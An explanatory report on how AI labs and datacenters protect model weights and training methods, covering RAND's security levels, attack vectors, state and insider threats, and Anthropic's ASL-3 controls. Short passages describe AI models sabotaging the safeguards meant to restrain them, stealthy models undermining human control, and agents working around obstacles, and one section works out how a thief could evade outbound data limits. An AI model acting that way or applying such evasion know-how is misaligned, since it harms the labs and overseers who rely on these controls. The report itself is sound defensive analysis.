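# Security Teams at AI Labs and Datacenters: Known Practice and Research on Catastrophic Threats

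## What security teams protect and what they do

Security teams at AI labs protect their company's systems, people and models from attack. An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Cloud companies, which rent out computing at very large scale, and datacenter operators also have security teams. The labs depend on those teams because the labs often train and run their models on machines they do not own.

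Most of the work would be familiar to a security engineer at a bank or a large software company. Staff decide who may log in to which system, watch for intruders, vet suppliers and guard buildings. Some of the attackers are less familiar, including state attackers (an intelligence service or military unit, or a group working for one) and possibly the AI systems themselves, which now carry out long tasks inside company networks. It is far from clear that existing defences would stop either, so a security team has to divide its effort between applying the defences it has and finding new ones.

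### What there is to steal or sabotage

Model weights are the numbers inside a model that are set during training, and they determine how it responds to any input. They are stored as files, so someone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without its developer knowing. Anthropic says its cloud security staff must protect weights, customer data and training datasets. In an advertisement for a different job, it gives a broader list of what a lab has at stake: the models, the research, the company's safety commitments and the infrastructure that keeps its model Claude available to customers.

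Training methods, which include code, settings and the knowledge of which experiments failed, are harder to guard than weights. A large model's weights are big files, so copying them out takes time and leaves traces in network traffic, whereas a training method may fit in a short document or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. A thief who has the methods and enough computing power can also train the next model, which the weights alone would not allow.

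Training data is valuable because companies spend heavily to collect, license and clean it. Losing user data mainly harms customers, whose conversations and documents may contain medical questions or trade secrets.

An attacker may also want to alter a model rather than steal it. Anyone who can change the training data, the training code or the machines can try to ruin a training run or plant a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue. If the sabotage succeeds, the owner may release the altered model without noticing. Backups help only if somebody notices the change and knows which copy is clean. The saboteur could also be an AI model. OpenAI's safety policy lists "undermining safeguards" as a risk that needs more research, and its examples include a model that plants vulnerabilities in the code of the safeguards meant to restrain it.

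### Why theft of weights could be catastrophic

Theft of the weights would be expensive for any lab, because it would have to compete with a model it had paid to train. The argument that theft could also be catastrophic depends on what happens to a model's safeguards once someone else has it.

Companies make this argument in their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve such policies. Eleven of them contain commitments on securing weights (the exception is Naver, a South Korean internet company). Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, trains its models to refuse harmful requests and monitors their outputs for misuse, but says that such measures generally work only while the models are securely in its possession. A thief can run the model without monitoring and train it further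 until it stops refusing. The developer also cannot cut off the thief's access, as it could by closing a customer's account.

The harm from a stolen or leaked model depends on what the model can do. The threats METR found most often in companies' safety policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI, for example, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If a model at that threshold leaked, more people could attempt to create those threats. A model that automates AI research adds to the danger less directly, because a thief could use it to build more powerful models outside any company's safety rules. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for models that speed up AI research than for models at its first thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks.

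California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition applies to a developer's storage of a model as well as its use, so careless storage can count.

Two conditions weaken the argument for extreme protection. Large models need a lot of specialised hardware, which not every thief has, though a thief could also publish the weights for others to run. And if an equally capable model is already free to download, stealing one adds little danger. Meta's policy partly allows for this by making the security measures for moderate-risk models depend on how it plans to release them. The argument therefore applies to models that are more capable than those anyone can already get.

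### The functions of a security team

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies, has published a baseline for this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* draws on what member companies have published and on discussions with their security experts. The Forum itself says that most of the practices draw heavily on existing cybersecurity, and the principles at the head of the list are indeed old ones:

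- Defence in depth: several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not open the whole system.
- Least privilege: each person and program gets only the access its work requires.
- Quorum-based access: a critical operation needs two or more administrators acting together.
- Separation of duties: no single person or team can carry out an operation with broad effects alone.
- Zero trust: a system checks the identity of every user and device, even those already inside the company network.

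The rest of the list covers testing one's own defences, encrypting and backing up models, detecting insiders, responding to incidents, and following published standards such as ISO 27001. The Frontier Model Forum presents these as recommendations that may not suit every firm in every situation, so the list is poor evidence of what any one company has in place. It also dates from July 2024. The Forum promised more detailed briefs on practices unique to AI, but the two newer items under recent publications on its *AI Security Workstream* page are about using AI for cyber defence and imitating a model by training another on its answers.

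Job advertisements on the labs' own sites describe the work more concretely, though they show what a company wants done rather than what it has achieved. The advertisements below are undated.

**Identity and access.** In many companies, an engineer who once needed access to a system keeps it for years, and anyone who steals that engineer's login gets the access too. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* tasks the manager with replacing such standing privileges. Routine access would become automatic, access to sensitive systems would be narrow and temporary, and emergency overrides would be rare. The manager would also work out permissions for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks for someone. Each agent would be allowed particular actions for a limited time and would never share a login with a person.

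**Cloud and infrastructure security.** This function protects the clusters of chips on which models train and run. Engineers in OpenAI's *Principal Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* role build the proxies through which traffic enters and leaves, and the systems that manage encryption keys. An outbound proxy prevents programs inside the cluster from contacting arbitrary addresses and lets staff block or record large transfers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, but this leaves a gap because a machine ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory while a machine processes it, is designed to close that gap, but the Forum's list does not mention it.

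**Detection and response.** Engineers write detections, which are rules that raise an alarm on suspicious activity, and playbooks, which set out how to respond to an alarm. A rule might raise an alarm when a program reads the weights for the first time. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* puts the engineer in charge of responding to incidents, from outside attacks to insider threats, and requires turns on call.

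**Insider risk.** An insider threat is harm done by a person or AI system with legitimate access. Because the login is valid, detection rules have to identify unusual patterns of use. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* covers rules for detecting access abuse and intellectual property theft, and the engineer also supplies evidence to investigators and to the legal and personnel departments. The Frontier Model Forum adds less technical measures, such as labelling sensitive information and training employees to notice warning signs in colleagues.

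**Physical security.** Someone who can touch a server may be able to get around protections that stop a remote attacker. The main task of OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* is to set common standards for door access, video surveillance and intrusion detection across very different datacenter sites. OpenAI also expects the engineer to design, install and repair systems, and to travel about a quarter of the time.

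**Supplier checks.** A chip or circuit board can arrive with a fault or a hidden modification. Anthropic has advertised for a *Supply Chain Security & Assurance Lead* to assess vendors and approve hardware before it enters the datacenters that Anthropic operates itself. Anthropic says in the advertisement that this function "does not exist today". The company is moving from renting cloud computing, where the provider does much of this checking, to running its own machines. Large cloud companies have done these checks for years, under frameworks written by the US standards institute NIST.

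**Penetration testing.** Staff attack their own company, with permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. According to a job board's summary, Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* leads mock attacks on cloud systems, employees' computers and bare-metal servers. Some of these are "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together, and some use scenarios specific to AI.

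**Compliance.** Companies promise customers and regulators protections, and someone has to check that the products provide them. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Product Lifecycle Assurance* builds checks into the tools that engineers use to release software, so that the company quickly notices when a product no longer meets a security or privacy claim. Anthropic hires people to obtain US government approvals such as FedRAMP, which cloud services need before federal agencies can use them.

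Compliance does not determine which risks matter most. Anthropic says in its job posting *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* that conventional governance, risk and compliance was not designed for a company like Anthropic. It wants engineers who can estimate how likely and severe a risk is, then argue for fixing it now, accepting it or putting it off. It would also like them to know "what compliance does and does not buy you".

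### Team size and budget

There are no established figures for how many people these teams employ, what they cost, or how they divide their effort among the functions above. The closest thing to an organisation chart is Anthropic's *Security Teams*, an undated guide for job candidates. The guide's origin is unconfirmed, and it is hosted outside the company's own domain. If the guide is accurate, Anthropic has separate groups for application security, developer security, infrastructure, identity, shared security software, incident response, detection systems, operating systems and hardware. The guide gives no headcounts.

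OpenAI's job advertisements list pay of $401,000 to $510,000 for the principal infrastructure engineer and $205,000 to $335,000 for the physical security engineer, excluding shares in the company. Pay at that level suggests that the labs take the work seriously, but it also depends on seniority and on what rivals offer, and it cannot show how a team divides its time. Counting vacancies would not help much either, because a fully staffed team does not advertise.

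### The groups beside the security team

Three other groups at an AI lab do work that outsiders easily confuse with security.

Some staff block misuse by customers who log in legitimately and then use the model for fraud or to write malware. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team does this, and it has its own testers, who look for ways to manipulate accounts or cheat the payment system. OpenAI has a department for the same purpose called Intelligence and Investigations, which is separate from Security. However, OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* belongs to a team inside Security that pursues both people who try to break into OpenAI's systems and people who misuse its models, and one group of attackers may well do both.

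Other staff test models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* is a job in a small research group within the company's Policy organisation. The group studies what AI systems can do and builds defences against those abilities, whereas a "red team" in ordinary security attacks its own company's network. Most of the policies that METR compared require stronger protection for model weights when a model approaches a threshold of dangerous ability, so the test results in effect determine when the security team must meet a higher standard.

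Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and to detect when it does not. Security teams have to plan for the possibility that they fail. The two jobs overlap when an AI agent has access to company systems, because a misbehaving agent is then an insider threat. Google DeepMind gives the hypothetical example of a model so aware of its situation and so stealthy that monitoring its outputs could no longer rule out the model undermining human control. Close monitoring, the usual safeguard against insiders, would then be insufficient.

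OpenAI divides responsibility for that problem between teams. The identity team in Security handles the permissions of OpenAI's agents. The *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, a job in Intelligence and Investigations, covers models on the platform that show unexpected independence, such as persisting at a task or working around an obstacle.

### Known practice, adaptation and research

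The cases that follow sort security work into three kinds, according to how much of the solution already exists.

Known practice means applying a control (a specific protective measure) that is already in a published standard or in routine use in other industries. One example is two-party control, which Anthropic recommended for AI labs in *Frontier Model Security* (2023). Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. An engineer would have to ask a colleague for access, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic pointed out that bank vaults with two keys follow the same principle, that medicine and food manufacturers use similar reviews, and that large technology companies already worked this way. It also thought that young labs without large budgets could manage it. Known practice can still be hard work, and a company that neglects it is exposed even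 to ordinary attackers.

Adaptation means modifying a known control so that it works on AI clusters and in AI research. OpenAI's permissions for AI agents are an example. Limiting each user to the access it needs is an old idea, but access systems were designed for employees and predictable programs, and AI agents are neither. Much of the work of adaptation is less visible and consists of getting people to accept a control. Anthropic wants a manager to lead efforts to harden employees' computers and reduce outbound network traffic, while weighing each step against the speed of research. Researchers move large amounts of data and constantly change their software, so a restriction that an accounting department would hardly notice can stop an experiment.

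Research here means work on a security problem that no known method yet solves. Google DeepMind's policy may describe one such problem. The company recommends its security level 4, on a scale in line with RAND's security levels for model weights, for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's teams improving AI capabilities. It says the frontier AI field as a whole must take this on. It also calls AI security an area of active research and expects the concrete measures for every level to change substantially. The policy only states the problem, and Google DeepMind may mean either that nobody knows how to reach the level or that one company's effort is wasted if its competitors leak equivalent models. Only the first reading would make it a research problem.

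New tools do not by themselves turn security work into research. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their security engineers to use AI models to detect and investigate attacks, which may speed up their work considerably. But an engineer who uses a model to sort alarms is still doing a known job, unless the alarms concern a threat that no existing method can catch.

Work can also change category when new standards are published. In 2023, a team that applied secure software development methods to AI models was adapting them. Anthropic urged NIST that year to extend its framework for secure software development to AI models, arguing that producing and deploying a model is almost identical to building and deploying software. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum could refer companies to a NIST publication on that subject, so a team that applies those methods to models now is following a published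 standard.

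## RAND's security levels: what is known and what still needs research

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, created a widely used scale for how well a lab protects its model weights. Its five security levels run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states even when they make a theft their top priority. RAND (2024) set out the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of whom held senior posts at AI companies.

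RAND looked only at the theft and copying of weights. Its scale does not cover sabotage of a model or misuse by its customers, so a high level does not mean that a company has protected its training runs from tampering.

### The attacks and the attackers

RAND collected 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
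|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
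| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes a model run harmful code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software that the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Training an agent who then applies for a job at the lab |

Only five of the 38 attack methods are specific to AI. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 in the real world, some with very modest means. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, in which attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

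The AI-specific attacks are the least understood. They include model distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model to imitate the original's answers. Most of the experts agreed that nobody could say with confidence how feasible these attacks were, and RAND called for more research.

RAND divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each security level is the protection needed against the class with the same number. OC1 covers amateurs; OC2 covers professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target; and OC3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The classes apply to individual operations, so one state can appear in two of them. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 standard operations a year, which belong to OC4. The handful it gives top priority belong to OC5.

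RAND's examples for these classes are hackers, criminals, terrorists, employees and states, but not AI systems that work against their owners. In *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting datacenters and weights, Lisa Thiergart urged labs to treat their AI systems as a new kind of insider threat.

### How RAND estimated feasibility

RAND scored how feasible every attack vector is for every class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed. When it released the report, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning stack, the software that engineers use to build and run it. An amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of success, while the most sophisticated and best-resourced state would have a more than 80 percent chance.

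For these figures, RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with defences at SL1, so the 80 percent does not apply to a well-defended lab. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so the figure is not the chance of stealing them. The estimate allows for the possibility that the flaw does not exist, that the attacker cannot exploit it, or that the attacker decides the risk is too great.

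A low score can still mean serious danger if many people try. If ten amateurs each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 89 percent of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, since ten people looking for the same flaw will all fail if it doesn't exist, but RAND makes the same general point about repeated attempts.

The scores are expert judgements, not calculated averages. RAND asked experts for estimates, showed them the provisional results, revised these and then held workshops where the experts could argue with one another. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. They agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states, so the scores for OC4 and OC5 are the least certain. RAND suspects its assessment may be too low, because states' most advanced operations often stay hidden for years and many never become public.

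RAND used the scores to help decide which security level each defence belongs in. It started by placing each defence against a particular attack in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack, then adjusted the lists with the experts' advice. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it. Eight of the attack vectors are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs defences against them only if it wants to withstand states.

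### SL1 and SL2: known practice

A company reaches SL1 by limiting each user's access, requiring a second proof of identity at login, installing updates fairly often and buying commercial security products. RAND advises companies at this stage not to build their own tools, because doing so is more likely to create new flaws than to fix old ones. These measures are all known practice, but they reliably stop only the least capable attackers.

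SL2 requires the same kind of work, done thoroughly. The company keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, holds all encryption keys in a key management system, and gives staff hardware security keys for sensitive actions. It also brings in outside testers and pays bug bounties to people who report flaws. Covering every system is difficult, and one missed system may be enough for an attacker to get in.

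Some measures at SL2 need adapting to AI. The company has to monitor copies of the weights across its network and confine them to a few controlled systems. Many later protections depend on this. RAND also lists a few techniques for making the model harder to attack, such as putting secret text in front of each user's prompt. The experts were unsure how well many of the AI-specific techniques work, but they largely agreed on the rest of SL1 and SL2.

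SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

### SL3: controls adapted to weights

At SL3, a company must assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps because the attacker works there. Many of the measures are still known practice, including a programme for detecting insider threats, constant penetration testing, honeypots (decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them) and compliance with NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive information. The company also needs two independent layers of security.

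The main adaptation is to restrict how staff use the weights. A researcher who wants to run a model or train it further seldom needs to read the whole weights file, so RAND recommends that staff reach the weights only through a small, simple program that permits certain operations and makes copying difficult. Restricted interfaces are an old idea in security, but engineers still have to build one that fits the lab's research tools, and researchers have to work within its limits.

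The experts disagreed over how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab could not be secure unless it cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that a good interface eases the conflict, since a person who can use the weights but not easily copy them poses less risk.

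### SL4: defences against ordinary state operations

States may hold large numbers of zero-days and be years ahead of public knowledge. RAND concludes that a company at SL4 should no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the points where security matters most. It needs four independent layers of defense because some may fail.

One of the hardware measures is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. This old control is unusually useful for protecting weights because they are so large. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and at an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to remove a single terabyte. The experts disagreed about this measure too. Some thought that rate limits were extremely effective and would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they would achieve little and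 severely harm normal work.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, to protect weights while a machine is using them. In mid-2024 RAND described the technology as nascent and not ready for production, but the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, and RAND thought it feasible in the near term. Confidential computing therefore counts as adaptation, because the principle was known but suppliers and labs still had to make it work for large models.

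The human measures at SL4 are more intrusive. A company vets its investors, bans unauthorised devices, occasionally tests employees' integrity and lets the security team refuse compromises that other departments want. It also needs staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies. None of this requires a scientific discovery, but it would change working life at a lab.

### SL5: what RAND called not yet possible

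RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that one could plausibly claim would thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Some of the level's measures have precedents in government. Except when a model is in production use, the company keeps its weights on a completely isolated network and makes it impossible for even authorised staff to carry large amounts of data out of the room. It applies protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information. Other measures go further, such as making every response take the same time so that an attacker cannot learn anything from response times. The level has eight independent layers of security.

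Serving customers is the hardest part, because a commercial model has to answer requests over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could protect a connected system from a determined and capable state. It recommended developing something like a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret key on request and never releases it. An AI version would hold the weights, accept a prompt and return only the answer. A lab cannot simply buy a bigger module, however, because a large model's weights fill terabytes, far more than a secret key, and need many chips working together.

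Whether developing SL5 counts as research in the sense used here is debatable. RAND says that several SL5 measures still need to be developed, but also that it avoided solutions that require novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. By that account, SL5 is a very large engineering project. But at least part of it could be called research, because nobody had shown how to run a commercial model at this level. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still ranks protecting weights against the strongest adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes specialised hardware for settings where the secure areas inside existing chips would not be safe enough. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out to define the level in more detail.

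The experts disagreed about what would stop the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, more engineering would raise the attacker's costs without making the weights safe.

### The SL3 standard of August 2026

The 2024 report left companies to work out most of the details. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, turns the third level into a list of 262 controls. RAND adapted them from NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The 2024 list has a similar number, 30, if we exclude the eight that probably only states could carry out.

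RAND designed the controls so that an organisation could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. If that is realistic, a lab that wants to resist criminals and insiders can do so without waiting for research, by applying the controls that carry over directly and adapting the others to its clusters and its researchers' habits. Experts in 2024 disagreed about some details of SL3, but only about whether to make the list slightly stricter or looser.

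The timetable is an estimate of what a company could do, and an earlier RAND estimate gives some reason for caution. In May 2024, RAND named seven priorities for labs: central control of all copies of the weights, fewer authorised people, hardened interfaces, outside testing, defence in depth, insider threat programmes and confidential computing. It said that none was widely implemented and that labs could achieve all of them within a year. Labs can still fail to adopt a feasible measure because it costs money, slows researchers down or lacks a senior manager's support.

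NIST is also adapting the same catalogue by writing overlays for the use and development of AI. An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adjusted for a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026), a draft plan for one overlay, assumes that an organisation already has NIST's "moderate" set of ordinary controls in place. NIST asked for comments on this working assumption, which matters because an overlay would not protect much if those basic controls were missing.

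### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety and security chapter sets a security goal that states which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

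Most of the measures the Code recommends are known practice, such as encrypting weights, restricting access to them and getting independent security reviews. It also recommends confidential computing, which needs adaptation. Companies may choose other measures if they achieve the same goal.

California's SB 53 is less specific. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Unlike RAND's scale, this duty covers tampering as well as theft. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so the protection it requires depends largely on what each company promises in its framework.

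Neither set of rules requires a company to solve an open research problem in security. A company could voluntarily take on such a problem by signing the Code and choosing a security goal that includes defending against a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Training methods and ideas

RAND's 2024 report left out training methods, partly because they are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, extends the scale to cover them. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The insight may concern a model's initial training, later refinements or ways of running the finished model more cheaply. Raw data and public knowledge do not count.

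These ideas are worth stealing. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would not have obtained a working model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. The theft would have been worth much less to someone without chips, data and engineers.

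Rate limits and restricted interfaces do little to stop an idea from leaking. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these.

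The report lists 44 attack vectors and five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Its participants rated human intelligence and weaknesses in a company's staff or procedures as highly feasible routes for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Insights can also leak without a spy, for example when an employee says too much in a conference talk. However, this evidence is thinner than the evidence on weights. Twenty experts rated feasibility on a binary scale, and RAND converted their ratings into scores from 1 to 5. A high score may therefore reflect how many experts thought an attack feasible more than how likely it is to work.

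The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know the whole of a method and few machines hold it. The first two insight levels are ordinary good practice and put little burden on staff. ISL3 adds formal data classification, separate networks, insider threat programmes and supplier checks, and RAND believes labs can probably start on all of these now. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company may need shielded rooms, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication, possibly with help from the state.

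Governments have long experience with controls of this kind, so the top insight levels depend less on unknown technology than SL5 does. These levels are hard to reach because AI researchers make progress by talking to one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for ideas than for weights, and they do not say which ideas deserve such protection. A company might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods.

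### Where the labs stand

RAND did not intend its levels as a compliance regime, and public knowledge of a particular lab's level comes mostly from estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, gave her own estimate that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, while others were well behind. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated flatly that no company met SL3.

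On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Other outlets that summarised the report did not name the assessors or explain how they applied RAND's scale.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes one person on the record, Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers. This makes the general picture believable but does not confirm the exact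 rating.

A lab at SL3 would probably stop organised criminals and disgruntled employees, but a lab just below it might not. A lab can have several SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3, because strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, a thief could avoid the lab's best defences by stealing an extra copy of the weights from a poorly guarded server.

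Neither rating means that a theft has taken place. According to *חשש בארה"ב*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one or arguably two leaks of leading models, from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because state operations can stay hidden for a long time.

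If the ratings are right, OpenAI and Anthropic still had work to do at SL3 more than two years after RAND published the scale, although RAND designed its SL3 controls to be feasible within six to 12 months. Part of the reason is probably that tighter security can hinder their main business. Rosen said isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access could slow model development. OpenAI told reporters that model security was one of its main priorities, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), and Anthropic said countering advanced state attackers would take more investment. An Anthropic spokesperson said that, to improve its security, the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and reassigned dozens of employees, ynet reported.

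## Anthropic: baseline hardening and two research projects

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level on Anthropic's own scale for measuring its protections. Anthropic defined it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company intends to protect its models as they become more dangerous. The standard covers customers who might use a model to help make weapons and thieves who might take the weights, and the security team is responsible for the part on theft. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3 because both are mainly about criminals and ordinary insiders, but a company could meet one without meeting the other.

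Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, as a precaution, when it released Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than an earlier one on tests related to weapons, and Anthropic could not rule out that it would significantly help people with a basic scientific education build weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model needed this much protection. It described the measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

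### The measures of May 2025

Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls, and it describes four of them in some detail: two-party control, software control on staff machines, change management, and limits on outbound data. The first three are known practice, and Anthropic regards only the limits on outbound data as experimental.

Anthropic recommended two-party control to AI labs in 2023. It now enforces this automatically for access to its model weights and also requires a physical security key. A thief who takes over one employee's account would still have to deceive or recruit someone else.

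Anthropic introduced allowlisting on staff computers, so they run only programs the company has approved. Traditional antivirus software instead blocks programs it recognises as harmful and lets the rest run. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its detection software together block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices.

Anthropic also protects its code through change management. In the repositories most important to the weights and to security, some changes now need extra reviews, every change is cryptographically signed, and named teams own the critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that engineers don't lose much time. This is sensible, but it gives a model a small role in checking the code that protects models. A company worried about its AI systems as insider threats would need to watch how far that role grows.

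Besides these four measures, Anthropic describes a long list of standard security practices, from segmented networks to honeypots. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security, just inside the 5–10% its policy anticipated. Public staffing figures like this are rare, but this one includes "security-adjacent" jobs, so the security team itself was presumably smaller.

Anthropic said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, which are the gaps a thief would look for.

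### Limits on outbound data

A thief who reaches the weights still has to transfer them out, which takes as long as the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. (RAND's figure of 11 days is for one mega*byte* per second, which is eight times faster.) Slowing the transfer from two hours to three months gives defenders many chances to notice a theft that might otherwise be over before the engineer on call had understood the alarm.

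These rates are illustrations, not Anthropic's own settings. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risks from its models, describes their weights as "multi-terabyte", which is larger than the example. Three terabytes would take about 278 days at the slower rate.

A thief can shorten these times by using several routes out at once. Ten separate routes, each limited to 1 megabit per second, would cut the 93 days to about nine, so the limit has to apply to all the routes combined. The thief could also store each weight in four bits instead of 16, which makes the file a quarter of the size but the model somewhat worse. Slowing a theft helps the defender only if somebody is watching for it.

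In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until a thief who had otherwise thoroughly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. To set the limits, engineers first had to find out what data was leaving and why, and Anthropic says this work already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also regards the limits as preparation for air gaps, which it thinks it may eventually need.

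Low limits are easiest to set on a cluster that only trains models or runs experiments, because little has to leave it apart from logs and results. A cluster that answers users sends data out all day. Suppose it produces a million tokens per second, each a fragment of text about four characters long. That is roughly 4 megabytes, or 32 megabits, per second, without counting images, files or the overhead of encryption. The limit has to be higher than that, with room for the busiest hour of the day, or users will wait. But at 32 megabits per second, a thief could copy out a terabyte in less than three days. A thief who added only a tenth to the normal traffic would need about a month, and the extra traffic might look like a small rise in demand.

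A limit on total volume is therefore much weaker on such a cluster. The defender needs more selective controls, such as limits on each connection or a check that every outgoing message is a genuine answer to a user.

Anthropic also has to move the weights to the clusters that serve Claude. It sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so complete copies probably have to travel between sites. Each legitimate transfer needs an exception to the traffic limit that a thief cannot use. Most of the work in applying traffic limits to AI clusters is adapting them to needs like this.

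### The dispute over Anthropic's own standard

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, some insiders, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target. The requirement excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

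In May 2025, the same month it activated the standard, Anthropic changed which insiders its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the change, dated 14 May, as a minor revision to a footnote. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

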